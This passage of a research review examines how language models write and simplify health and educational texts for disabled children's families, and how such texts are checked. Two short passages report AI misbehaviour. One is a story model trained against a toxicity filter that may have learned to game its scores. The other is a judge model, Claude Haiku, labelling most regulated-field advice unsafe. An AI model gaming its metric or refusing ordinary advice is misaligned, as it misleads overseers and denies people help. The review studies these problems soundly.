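The second phase, a pilot randomized trial with 127 caregivers, began in June 2025. Their children were up to 14 years old and didn't need to have hip dysplasia. The researchers trained one group face to face to use a model. They showed the caregivers how to write a prompt, practised with the case of a one-year-old girl and explained how to check answers against guidelines or with a professional, then supported the group for two weeks. The other group read web pages by themselves. The paper describes these pages as official sources, but the example it cites is Wikipedia.

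| Outcome | Model group after the intervention | Web group after the intervention | Model group two weeks later | Web group two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in finding and judging online health information (8 to 40) | 33.6 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 30.9 |
| Knowledge of hip dysplasia (0 to 10) | 7.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |

The first of these was the trial's main outcome. Both groups improved, and the model group ended up about two points ahead on confidence and one point ahead on knowledge. Caregivers in the model group also saw the health risks as more serious. The two groups differed little in how actively they looked for health information.

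These gains may not have come from the model. One group had a teacher, a worked example and two weeks of help, while the other was given only reading material. A similar course on how to use a search engine might have worked just as well. To find out, the researchers would have to give both groups the same training and support, with only one group using a model. They registered the trial in late August, after it had begun, so readers can't confirm from the public record that they had chosen the main outcome in advance.

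Another limitation of the confidence score is that caregivers rated themselves. A mother may feel better able to judge health information and still not notice that a warning is missing. The researchers could have tested this by giving both groups a leaflet with a safety instruction removed and counting how many caregivers noticed. The trial also didn't measure whether any child saw a doctor sooner or got better care. Measuring this would require a trial among parents of newborns or of children who have the condition.

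### Epilepsy, Down syndrome and general paediatric studies

There is much less evidence for other conditions. *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care*, a review from September 2026, lists a test of ChatGPT-3.5 on 378 common questions about epilepsy, but the questions weren't specific to children and the model is now very old. *Large language model–assisted support among caregivers of patients with epilepsy*, also from September 2026, covers the burden on caregivers who use models, not the accuracy of what they read. Comparable tests for Down syndrome seem to be missing. This gap is serious because children with Down syndrome often have heart, hearing or thyroid problems, and a leaflet that leaves out the recommended checks could delay treatment.

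Some evidence comes from children's health in general. *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* (August 2026) describes a Chinese study that randomly assigned health professionals and patients' families to rate asthma materials written by either a model or experts, without telling them which. On a questionnaire with a maximum of 95 points, professionals gave the model's materials 76.2 and the experts' 73.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Families gave the model's materials 68.8 and the experts' 64.2. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models in generating and optimizing educational materials*, tested six newer models on materials about home oxygen for premature babies, focusing on making the text easier to read.

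The asthma result may not apply to children with disabilities. Most families of a child with asthma need similar instructions on how to use an inhaler and when to call for help, and those instructions appear many times in a model's training data. But two children with cerebral palsy may need different exercises, and an exercise that helps one could hurt the other.

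## Meaning lost when text is made easier to read

When a language model rewrites a leaflet in simpler words, it can leave out a warning that parents need. Teachers and clinics ask for such rewrites because many children with disabilities, and some of their parents, can't follow the original. The simpler version may be the only one these readers can use, so they can't check it against the original.

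### Plain language and Easy Read

Plain language is ordinary prose for the general public that uses common words and clear sentences. US federal guidelines aim for a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, as Kumar, Glazko and colleagues explain in *Beyond Readability Metrics* (2026).

Easy Read simplifies text further than plain language does. SARTAC, a US centre that helps people with disabilities speak up for themselves, published the guide *Writing Easy Read Content* in 2023. In it, each sentence gets its own paragraph and picture, with at most five sentences to a page. The guide includes one story in both styles. The plain-language version has "someone stole their cow, which made the children upset". The Easy Read version gives the theft its own sentence, then adds, "The children got upset that their cow got stolen." The repetition spares the reader from working out what "which" refers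 to, though it looks clumsy.

The Greater London Authority's *FAQ* on Easy Read recommends it for people with learning disabilities (the British term for intellectual disabilities), people who find reading and writing difficult, and people using a second language. Some guidelines for readers with intellectual disabilities cap the reading level at third grade and require at least 92% of words to be common.

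The right way to simplify a text depends on why a child finds reading hard. A girl with dyslexia may follow a complicated argument when someone reads it aloud, so an Easy Read version would leave out ideas she could have understood. A boy with an intellectual disability may read every word of a plain-language page and still need someone to explain what insurance is. For a deaf child who grew up with a sign language, written English may be a second language, and idioms could be harder for her than the ideas. A teacher who types only "make this easier" gives the model no information about which of these difficulties the child has.

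### What a model does to a sentence

When a model simplifies a text, it replaces rare words, splits long sentences, deletes material and adds explanations. It can deal with a difficult term by either explaining it or deleting it. SARTAC's *Overview of Accessible Formats* (2024) gives two rewrites of a sentence about autistic students who had trouble getting information on disability accommodations. One keeps "accommodations" and explains that these are changes that make things easier for people with disabilities. The other ends at "it is hard to get information", so the reader does not learn what the information was about.

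Conditions are easy to lose in this way, because they make sentences long. Here is an invented instruction from a leaflet about a painkiller:

> Give one tablet for pain up to three times a day, unless your child is dehydrated.

Version A keeps the limits and explains the hard word:

> You can give one tablet for pain. Do not give more than three tablets in one day. Do not give any if your child is dehydrated. This means that her body does not have enough water.

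Version B is shorter:

> Give one tablet for pain three times a day.

Suppose a girl has had diarrhoea since the morning and complains of a headache. Some painkillers can damage the kidneys of a dehydrated child. Her mother would withhold a painkiller if she had version A but give it if she had version B.

Leaving out "up to" causes harm more slowly. Three tablets was the most a child could have in a day, but the simplified text makes it look like the regular daily dose. A father whose son felt better after one tablet at breakfast might still give him two more that day, and continue with three a day all week.

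A model could also replace "unless" with the more common word "if". Parents who followed the instruction would then give the tablet when the child *is* dehydrated.

### Why the dangerous version scores as easier

Many people check a simplified text with a readability score. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which researchers devised for the US Navy in the 1970s, computes a US school grade from the length of words and sentences:

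> grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Flesch–Kincaid grade level of version A is 0.39 × (36 ÷ 4) + 11.8 × (45 ÷ 36) − 15.59, or 2.7. For version B, it is 0.39 × (9 ÷ 1) + 11.8 × (10 ÷ 9) − 15.59, or 1.0.

| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 1 | 21 | 6.1 |
| Original with "if" in place of "unless" | 16 | 1 | 20 | 5.4 |
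| Version A | 36 | 4 | 45 | 2.7 |
| Version B | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |

Both simplified versions average nine words a sentence, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from longer words such as "dehydrated". Version A scores as harder to read because it includes the warning. The version with "if" reverses the warning but still scores as easier to read than the original, because "if" has one syllable fewer than the word it replaces.

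A school or clinic that picks texts by grade could pick the wrong one. *Unlocking the Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Communication* (Amin, Skaggs and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that models often miss the reading level a person asks for. The researchers had ChatGPT write 36 explanations for each of 200 childhood conditions and symptoms, then chose the ones closest to the middle of each grade band. This is a clever way to match the reading level, but someone still has to check that the chosen explanation is complete.

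Readability scores can also miss a real improvement. In *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, patients found letters rewritten by ChatGPT-4 easier to understand, and the researchers found no loss of clinical information. But only one readability index improved significantly, because the added explanations made the letters longer.

Kumar and colleagues scored 33 plain-language documents that people at four US advocacy organizations had written about subjects such as new laws and budgets. The documents averaged grade 10.2, down from 14.7 for the originals, and only one scored at grade 6 or below. Staff still said their documents met the needs of the people they served. The scores were high partly because the writers couldn't drop some legal terms. The software may also have raised the scores by misreading the layout, since it recorded no headings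 in any of the documents, and a list without full stops can be counted as one very long sentence. But nobody tested whether readers understood the documents, so some may have been too hard.

### Kinds of error and how often they occur

*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) sorts the errors into 14 types. It treats a text as a set of facts and compares those in the original with those in the simplified version. A missing fact counts as lost information only if it matters to the reader; otherwise, removing it is good editing. The same deletion can therefore be right for one reader and wrong for another. For example, a mother needs the word "dehydrated", but her child doesn't if she only wants to know what the tablet is for.

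Teams in a 2024 research competition used various language models to simplify sentences from scientific abstracts, and ten annotators applied the scheme to the simplified sentences. The examples in this table are invented, and the percentages are shares of the annotators' 2,659 judgments. One sentence could have several errors.

| Error | What it could do to the tablet instruction | Share |
|---|---|---|
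| Important information lost | The warning about dehydration disappears | 19.6% |
| Material that doesn't belong | The model adds that syrup tastes better | 15.7% |
| Contradiction of the original | "Unless" becomes "if" | 13.5% |
| Too general | "One tablet" becomes "some medicine" | 11.5% |
| Change of topic | The model explains what simplification is | 5.7% |
| Too specific | "Pain" becomes "headache" | 5.1% |
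| Contradiction of general knowledge | "Dehydrated" comes out as "has a fever" | 0.9% |

The other seven types are faults of language or format, such as bad grammar and repeated sentences. In all, 69% of the judgments recorded at least one error.

That figure doesn't show how well a current chatbot would simplify a hospital leaflet, because the systems date from 2024 and sentences about telecoms research are unusually hard to simplify. The annotators also disagreed a lot. When five of them judged the same 104 sentences, they all agreed on whether a sentence had any error only 39% of the time. On errors such as contradictions and changes of topic, they agreed barely more often than chance. The order of the list, in which lost information came first, is more believable than the exact percentages.

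Kumar and colleagues studied texts closer to those that people with disabilities receive. In August and September 2025, five practitioners from three advocacy organizations reviewed 12 documents that GPT-4o had simplified with a prompt based on disability groups' guidelines. They found undefined terms in 11 documents, changes of meaning in five, an unsuitable structure in four and missing information in three. They counted 54 technical terms that needed explaining, none of which GPT-4o had explained. One original document defined a type of murder as killing by an act "imminently dangerous to another", but GPT-4o wrote that the law "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more".

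Rodgers's *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material* argues for using AI to write such versions and ends with an Easy Read version of the article, which Rodgers generated with an unnamed AI tool. This version changes one of the article's points and omits another. The article says that a European law requires product instructions and documentation to be understandable. In the Easy Read version, the law covers "information" in general, so a reader could believe she has a right that this law doesn't give her. The article also acknowledges that some organizations oppose any use of generative AI for accessible communication. The Easy Read version leaves this out, so the readers most affected by the dispute don't learn about it.

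Even an added explanation can be wrong. The glossary describes SSI, a US benefit, as being for people with "low income or few resources". Applicants must have both, and must also be disabled, blind or at least 65. A disabled reader would not learn from this definition that disability can help them qualify.

### Home oxygen for premature babies

Some premature babies go home with damaged lungs and need extra oxygen. In China, grandparents often help care for them, and some have had little schooling. In November 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether six models could write in Chinese for these caregivers. Four models came from US companies (OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-4.1) and two from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max).

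The researchers used three prompts. In the first, they asked for an easily understood text for family caregivers. In the second, they added that some grandparents had little education, and they required everyday words, short sentences and no professional terms. In the third, they asked the model to rewrite an existing article in that simple style. The 20 existing articles were by hospital departments, doctors and health media on WeChat, a Chinese social media platform. Each model wrote 20 texts per prompt, 360 in all.

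Two experienced neonatal nurses from the research team scored everything without knowing who had written it. The table gives the median for the articles and the range of the six models' medians. For accuracy, 1 is best and 5 means errors that could endanger life.

| Texts | Accuracy (1 to 5) | Quality (16 to 80) | Understandability | Clear actions to take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2 | 44.5 | 83% | 83% |
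| Ordinary request | 1 | 47.5–57 | 92–100% | 83–100% |
| Request for very simple text | 1 | 40.5–46.5 | 92–100% | 83–100% |
| Rewritten articles | 1 | 43.5–48.5 | 87–100% | 83% |

Asking for very simple text significantly lowered quality for all six models, with Qwen's score dropping from 57 to 40.5. Understandability didn't improve significantly, and it had little room to, because most texts already scored close to 100%. A teacher who adds "use the simplest words possible" to a prompt that already works may lose content without making the text easier to understand.

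Liu and colleagues suspect that the simplified texts lost detail, but they didn't measure completeness. The quality scale was designed for information about treatment choices, and it gives points for things that a very simple text may leave out for good reasons. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that a safety instruction was left out. The high accuracy scores don't rule this out, because a text can omit an instruction, such as to keep the oxygen away from the cooker, and still contain no false statements.

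The nurses found every model's rewrites of the 20 articles easier to understand than the originals, and Grok's and Qwen's rewrites were also of higher quality. The rewrites had better median accuracy scores than the articles, but the differences weren't significant. A model that rewrites an article may well keep the article's mistakes.

The team also analysed the texts with software for Chinese vocabulary and found that the rewrites used more precise words but a smaller variety of them, including fewer different nouns. The rewrites may have lost clutter, or they may have lost mentions of particular equipment and symptoms. Liu and colleagues recommend giving models a text that clinicians have already approved and a list of what the new version must not omit. No parent or grandparent read any of the 360 texts for the study.

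### Whether readers understand more

Other researchers have tested readers and found that simplification by a model often helps them. For *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google randomly assigned 4,563 US adults to read original texts, versions simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. The 31 texts covered six subjects, and each text had two multiple-choice questions. The paper doesn't give the date of the survey.

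People who could look back at the text answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version, a gain of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was far larger for biomedical articles (14.6 points) than for finance (5.5), aerospace and computing (3.8) or law (3.5). The overall gain was similar when people couldn't look back.

Much of the help seems to have come from explanations. The largest improvement, 38 points, was on a question about what a lung disease does. Gemini had kept terms such as "emphysema" and "fibrosis" and explained each in the same sentence.

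Children with disabilities might not benefit as much. The study excluded anyone under 18 and anyone who didn't use English as a main language, and 86% of the participants were extremely or very confident in their English. The explanations that helped the participants also made some sentences longer, which could make them too hard for a child who loses track of a sentence halfway through. The simplified texts were still far harder than Easy Read and had no pictures.

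The prompt was also unusual because Google's system revised it over 824 rounds, lowering its score whenever Gemini lost or distorted information. A teacher's one-line request is not refined in this way.

Readers' confidence rose in most subjects, including some where their scores hardly changed. Greater confidence without better understanding is dangerous when a parent is reading a medicine leaflet, because she sees less reason to ring the clinic.

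Smaller studies of medical documents also found gains. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults who joined online had a median comprehension score of 4 with GPT-4's letter and 2 with an ordinary one. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* found that people understood reports better after ChatGPT simplified them. Repeated checks found no lost medical information, so a model can simplify a medical text without dropping any, at least under test conditions.

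Results for consent forms were less reassuring. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, the average sentence shrank from 15 words to about nine, and the forms scored as much easier to read, but the rating for information about risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06) and may be due to chance, but it matters because the risks are what a parent most needs to know from a consent form.

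### Readers with disabilities

The tests with disabled readers that Guidroz and colleagues cite are much smaller. In one line of work, 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 without read German texts, and in another study, 23 people with dyslexia and 23 without read Spanish texts.

Earlier research described by Kumar and colleagues suggests that two common simplification methods, using more frequent words and adding linking words such as "because", don't reliably help people with intellectual disabilities draw conclusions from a text. For example, every word in "The pool is closed. We will go on Friday." is easy, but the reader has to work out that the trip has moved because the pool is closed. Adding "so" between the sentences helps only readers who can already connect the two facts.

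*Future of ADHD Care* (2024), by Berrezueta-Guzman, Kandil and colleagues, describes a student project at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden in which participants with and without ADHD took reading tests with and without ChatGPT's help. Comprehension generally fell in both groups when they used ChatGPT, but rose among participants who already had experience with it. The paper does not give the model version, but it must have been an early one. Using a chatbot while reading is also an extra task, and a child who is easily distracted may do better with a text prepared in advance.

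None of the studies in this section tested readers with hearing loss, and none tested what children with disabilities understood from a text that a model had simplified for them.

*A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026) notes that few studies have tested whether Easy Read guidelines work. A human writer or a model that follows every guideline may therefore be following some that don't help. According to Wikipedia's article *Easy read*, the company Photosymbols published a standard in January 2026 based on research with over 100 people with learning disabilities in the UK. Photosymbols also makes an AI tool that produces Easy Read, so it has a commercial interest.

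### Wider access, or Easy Read tested by its readers

Most documents have no simple version because writing one takes time, money and skill. Rodgers, who directs disability policy at Microsoft, which sells AI tools, argues that AI could let every school send home an Easy Read notice and every hospital give out discharge instructions that families understand.

Rodgers's better argument is that a printed page can't answer questions. Someone who doesn't understand "means-tested" can privately ask a model what it means, then ask for an example. A teenager who is embarrassed to ask her teacher a third time might keep asking a chatbot. Rodgers still considers human review of AI drafts "nonnegotiable".

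The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN, 2025) asks organizations not to use generative AI for plain language at all. Its staff tried several models and found big mistakes in every model's output. When they asked a model to lower the reading level of a text about autistic people's rights, it added sentences about rare and amazing talents. ASAN's point had been that people have rights whether or not they are talented. ASAN doesn't name the models or give the number of texts, so its statement shows that such errors happen but not how often.

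ASAN also objects that models write plain language as if only children read it. A 16-year-old who reads at a second-grade level needs short sentences about contraception or a job interview, but a model that goes by the reading level may write as if for a young child.

Disabled people also write and edit these texts for a living, and ASAN fears that AI will take their jobs. In *We want to understand the world we live in*, Šveřepa and El Amrani think AI could reduce this work but could also produce many more texts that need a reviewer. El Amrani has edited Easy Read for more than 15 years at Inclusion Europe, a disability organization in Brussels. The two writers add that people write bad Easy Read too. Some organizations publish a version that only announces that a document exists, without explaining what is in it.

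Other groups already accept the tools. The UK organization My Life My Choice recommends the Photosymbols tool on its *Easy Read* page, tells users to check the result for accuracy and suitable pictures, and offers its own checking service.

ASAN's ban makes most sense for texts about medicine, rights or safety, where a missing word can do lasting harm. If it covered every text, children would also lose simple versions of things like the lunch menu or next week's timetable, which nobody would pay an editor to write. Mistakes in those texts are usually easy to spot and correct.

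Readers should test both kinds of text, because a specialist who compares two versions can find a missing "unless" but can't tell whether a particular child will understand an "unless" that was kept. But Gross explains in *Plain Language* that reviewers with intellectual disabilities may be embarrassed to admit that they don't understand something. They may also have good reason to hide it, since others can use the admission to take away their right to vote or place them under guardianship. ASAN therefore spends time building trust in its review groups.

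Children learn to hide confusion, and a pupil asked "Do you understand?" will often just nod. Asking her to do something with the text works better. If an Easy Read page says to bring a coat unless it is hot, her teacher can show her pictures of a snowy day and a sunny beach and ask what she would pack for each.

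## How texts are checked before use, and what the checks miss

Before a teacher uses a text with a pupil, other people and programs may already have checked it. The prompt can forbid certain kinds of sentence, software can block offensive words, and a second language model can score the draft. A specialist may have rated a sample of similar texts, and an adult who knows the child may read this one. The child's response is the last check. A parent working alone at home has only the prompt, their own reading and the child's reaction, unless the product they use adds other checks.

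### Limits in the prompt

Rules in the prompt take almost no effort to add, and they apply before anyone has to correct a draft. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, published in April 2026, tested how much such rules help. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 24 questions under three conditions. In the first, the model had no information about the user. In the second, the prompt described a user who was autistic or dyslexic, had ADHD, or was autistic and had ADHD. The third added instructions, including one not to advise the user to mask or "seem normal". Two language models acting as judges then rated each of the 576 answers from 0 to 4 for how far it encouraged masking.

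| Prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Description of the user | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Description and instructions | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Describing the user barely changed the average score, while the instructions cut it by 36% for GPT-5 and 44% for Claude. A teacher who types only "she is autistic" therefore can't count on the model to leave harmless movements alone. The averages are low partly because only one of the four kinds of question invited advice on masking.

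The problem was also easy to recognize in those questions. One user asked, "How do I force myself to act more normal?" A father who types "not wiggling fingers while reading" wants much the same thing, but he doesn't use the word "normal", and the study didn't test requests like his.

A prompt can even make a model preserve a story's faults. When AdaptED Stories adapts an existing story to a pupil, its prompt instructs the model to keep the plot, moral and tone, as Enkhjargal and colleagues show in their appendix. If the original teaches that good listeners keep their hands still, the new version will teach the same lesson, using the pupil's name. Models also break rules stated in the prompt, so reviewers had to discard about a quarter of GPT-4o's Social Stories.

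### Automatic filters

A filter is a program that scores a text or searches it for listed words, then blocks or flags it. In *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) used a filter on stories for children from kindergarten to second grade, though not specifically for children with disabilities. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3, Granite 3.3 and Apertus, in four ways. Each of the 12 trained models wrote ten stories for each of 129 phonics lessons, or 1,290 stories per model.

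A free program called Detoxify then estimated how offensive each story was, from 0 to 1. The averages were close to 0. The researchers read the stories that scored far above the rest and found lines such as "you're too fat" and "this smells too stinky". Five or fewer stories in each set, or at most 0.4%, contained disturbing content like this.

That count covers only the stories that Detoxify scored high. Suppose another story contained the line "Everyone had to wait because Tom was slow again." It shames Tom without using any rude words, so Detoxify would probably score it near 0 and nobody would check it. The true number of disturbing stories may therefore be higher. Detoxify also flagged "the pig can gag", which is harmless in a phonics lesson that teaches short words like "pig" and "gag".

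One of the four training methods also rewarded the models for low Detoxify scores, and the researchers then used Detoxify to grade the stories. They acknowledge that a model trained this way may have learned to get low scores without writing better stories. No teacher, parent or child rated any of the stories. Shen and colleagues recommend adult oversight and stricter blocking of insults about appearance.

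Filters are especially weak on prejudice against disabled people. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), disabled people gave ableist comments an average toxicity score of 7.07, while the filters gave them 2.46. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude also underrated these comments. Their ratings were close to disabled people's when the prejudice was explicit, but further off when it was only implied. A school story is much more likely to contain implied prejudice, such as "Even Maya managed to join in."

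Checks can also flag acceptable language as harmful. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) found that many models labelled every sentence containing "aspie" as ableist, even when the prompt included judgments from people who disagreed. Some autistic people use the word for themselves. *AUTALIC* (2024), a collection of sentences for testing whether models recognize anti-autistic language, also found low agreement between models and human annotators. Autistic people disagree among themselves about what is offensive, so no filter setting would suit all of them.

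A filter can also check a different text from the one the child gets. *AutiHero* tests its English draft for metaphors and difficult words, then translates it into Korean. It has no automatic check of the Korean version because tools for measuring how hard Korean is to read are still limited. If the translation introduces an idiom, only the parent can catch it.

### Model judges and Krippendorff's alpha

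A language model used as a judge can respond to a text's meaning, unlike a word list, so a school could use one to check whether a story is patronizing. But the result is of little use if a second judge judges the same story differently, so researchers often use two and measure how well they agree.

The percentage of texts on which two judges agree can be very misleading when a fault is rare. Suppose both judges mark the same 100 stories as either patronizing or fine.

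| Stories marked patronizing | Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge marks 2, with none in common | 96% | −0.02 |
| Each judge marks 2, with 1 in common | 98% | 0.49 |
| Each judge marks 50, with 48 in common | 96% | 0.92 |

In the first row, the judges agree on 96 stories but never on which ones are patronizing. Krippendorff's alpha exposes this by comparing their disagreement with what chance would produce:

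> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The disagreement expected by chance is how often paired marks would differ if all 200 marks were shuffled and dealt out again in pairs. In the first row, only four of the marks are "patronizing", so 3.94% of the shuffled pairs would disagree. The judges actually disagree on 4% of the stories, which gives 1 − 4 ÷ 3.94, or about −0.02. In the third row, half the marks are "patronizing", so shuffled pairs would disagree about 50% of the time. Compared with that, the judges' 4% disagreement is very good.

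An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a scale such as 0 to 4, the calculation can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8, but accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

The two judges in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* reached 0.67 on only two of six features.

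| What the judges rated | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Encouraging masking | 0.81 |
| Validation (acknowledging the user's experience) | 0.70 |
| Treating the user's traits as an illness | 0.01 |
| Refusing to answer | −0.01 |
| Stereotyping | −0.03 |
| Infantilization (treating the user like a small child) | −0.70 |

The paper's text gives slightly higher values for the first two, 0.835 and 0.735, but both pass the threshold either way. The result for masking is fairly reliable, while the one for validation supports only tentative conclusions.

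Three of the other alpha values are close to zero, as one would expect if the faults were rare. When raters seldom mark an error, a few marks in different places can push alpha to zero or below even though the raters nearly always agree. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess academic writing, describes this effect.

However, rarity can't explain the agreement score of −0.70 for infantilization. If the marks were yes-or-no, two judges would have to disagree on about four answers in five to get a score that low. On this 0-to-4 scale, one judge may have regularly given a 1 where the other gave a 0. The score could also be a misprint.

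The paper takes the low scores for these faults as evidence that models are not broadly patronizing towards neurodivergent users. But the judges didn't agree on which answers were patronizing, so their scores can't establish that few were. No neurodivergent people rated the answers either.

Good agreement wouldn't prove the judges were right. Both were the same class of chat model as the ones they judged, so all of them may have tended to miss the same problems. The paper also cites earlier research in which models favoured text they had written themselves.

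Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six judges on a wider range of answers, which GPT-4o mini wrote in response to 356 requests. Of these requests, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The other 56 were about plainly harmful subjects such as violence and crime. Each judge rated the answers in English and in translations into five other languages.

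The judges were more consistent about violence than about advice. Command A, for example, gave advice answers the same safety verdict in different languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. GPT-4o mini, which was judging its own output, gave every advice answer the same safety verdict, so its alpha is undefined. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in such fields. A company could therefore make the same product look safe or dangerous by choosing a different judge.

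Texts for families resemble the advice much more than the violence. A leaflet about epilepsy medicine is calm and has a respectable subject, and any danger would be in the kind of detail that these judges handled badly.

### Checking facts with a model

A parent might also paste a leaflet into a chatbot and ask whether it is accurate. Carollo, Fong, Esposito and colleagues tested something similar in *Accuracy of Autism-Related TikTok Information in Italian* (2026). They took 408 statements about autism from 148 videos collected in October 2024. Three clinical experts from the team rated each statement as accurate, overgeneralized or inaccurate, and the middle rating served as the correct answer. The researchers then gave the statements, one at a time, to Gemini 1.5 Flash and what the paper calls ChatGPT 4.0 mini.

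| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Statements the model called accurate | 262 | 346 |
| Accurate according to the experts | 234 | 264 |
| Overgeneralized according to the experts | 16 | 61 |
| Inaccurate according to the experts | 12 | 21 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Precision is the share of the model's approvals that were correct. Of every 100 statements that ChatGPT approved, about 11 were false or too general, compared with about 24 for Gemini.

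Even these figures make the models look better than they are, because the experts considered 70% of all the statements accurate. A program that approved every statement would have had a precision of 0.70, only slightly below Gemini's 0.76. The 38 statements that the experts called inaccurate are a more informative test. ChatGPT approved 12 of them, nearly a third, and Gemini approved 21, more than half.

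ChatGPT was stricter, but it also questioned 51 of the 285 accurate statements. A parent who looks up several of these and finds nothing wrong may start ignoring the warnings.

The experts' labels were uncertain too. One pair agreed fairly well on which statements were inaccurate, scoring 0.79 out of 1, but the other two pairs scored only 0.17 and 0.28, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Both models were fast, cheap versions that are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But a newer model that checks one sentence at a time still won't detect that a leaflet leaves out advice on when to call a doctor.

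### Expert ratings and rare harm

A specialist can notice harm that a word filter would miss, such as a picture of a barbershop in which the customers seemed to be laughing at a boy. But specialists usually rate a small sample, and parents who use the model later get new texts that no specialist has read. Some of those texts may be harmful even if the specialists found nothing wrong with the sample.

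If a share *p* of all texts is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen texts include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 21 texts, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 13%. A researcher who finds no harmful content in 21 randomly chosen stories can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 13%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut for samples of more than 30. If nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, the upper limit on the rate of problems is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 21 stories, this gives 14%, slightly above the exact figure.

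| Texts rated, all clean | Upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful texts this would allow in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13% | 130 |
| 75 | 4% | 40 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. The second row applies to the 75 safeguarding questions that Hazel answered without an error. The first row would apply to AdaptED's 21 stories if they had no faults, but the therapists found faults in several. One harmful story among 21 raises the limit to about 21%.

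A researcher may also want to be more than 95% sure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at other confidence levels. At 99%, the shortcut becomes 4.6 ÷ *n*, so if 75 cases show no problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The calculation assumes that the sample resembles the texts people will generate later. Researchers tend to use titles such as "Visit to the Zoo", whereas a tired father may type "stop him screaming at Grandma". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also addresses how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. A therapist who reads a story at her desk can't see whether it keeps a child awake at night, so even 3,000 ratings that found no problems would not put an upper limit on how often that kind of harm occurs.

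When specialists find a bad text, the average score can hide it, as with the barbershop picture. The average can even be higher for the more dangerous set of texts. Suppose specialists score two sets of 100 medicine leaflets from 1 to 5. In the first set, 99 leaflets get a 5 and one gets a 1 because it gives a wrong dose that could poison someone. Every leaflet in the second set gets 4.8. The first set has the higher average, 4.96, although it contains the only dangerous leaflet.

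The same thing can happen within one text. If it gets a 5 on nine criteria and a 1 on safety, its average is 4.6. To prevent this, researchers can publish the lowest scores and the number of texts with a serious fault. Brown and colleagues had a sensible rule for Hazel that any "red flag", such as dangerous advice, reduced an answer's score to zero, but their paper gives only averages and no count of red flags.

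### Review by an adult who may trust the text too much

An adult who knows the child can catch faults that no outside specialist would see. For example, a mother would know that the line for the swings forms by the climbing frame, or that her son has never been afraid of dogs. But she may not know the right dose of a medicine, and she is unlikely to question an aim she chose for the text herself.

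Parents may also trust the text too readily. *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT* (Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which 116 parents rated texts about children's medication, sleep and diet. Each text was written either by an expert or by ChatGPT under an expert's supervision. The parents saw little difference in trustworthiness, expertise or accuracy. Where their ratings differed, they trusted ChatGPT's text more and were more willing to rely on it.

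The study is two years old. An expert had supervised what ChatGPT wrote, so the results don't show that parents believed false information, but they do suggest that parents' trust is a poor test of a text. Leslie-Miller and colleagues concluded that someone with expert knowledge has to check such texts first, because parents will rely on them.

Newer evidence on careless approval is indirect. In the 2025 AutiHero study, parents left the title and text of 160 of the 218 stories unchanged. Many of those stories may have needed no edits, so we can't tell from this how carefully the parents read them. In the 2026 AdaptED study, practitioners praised the stories for needing little editing. Enkhjargal and colleagues warn that practitioners may accept drafts without enough scrutiny when short of time, but didn't measure this.

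Researchers could measure how often reviewers miss faults by planting known faults in some drafts and counting how many of those drafts the reviewers approve. None of the studies of stories, education plans and leaflets described so far did this. The result would probably depend on how good the other drafts were. If only one story in 50 has a serious fault, a teacher who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time, and she will come to see checking as a waste of effort.

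### Watching the child

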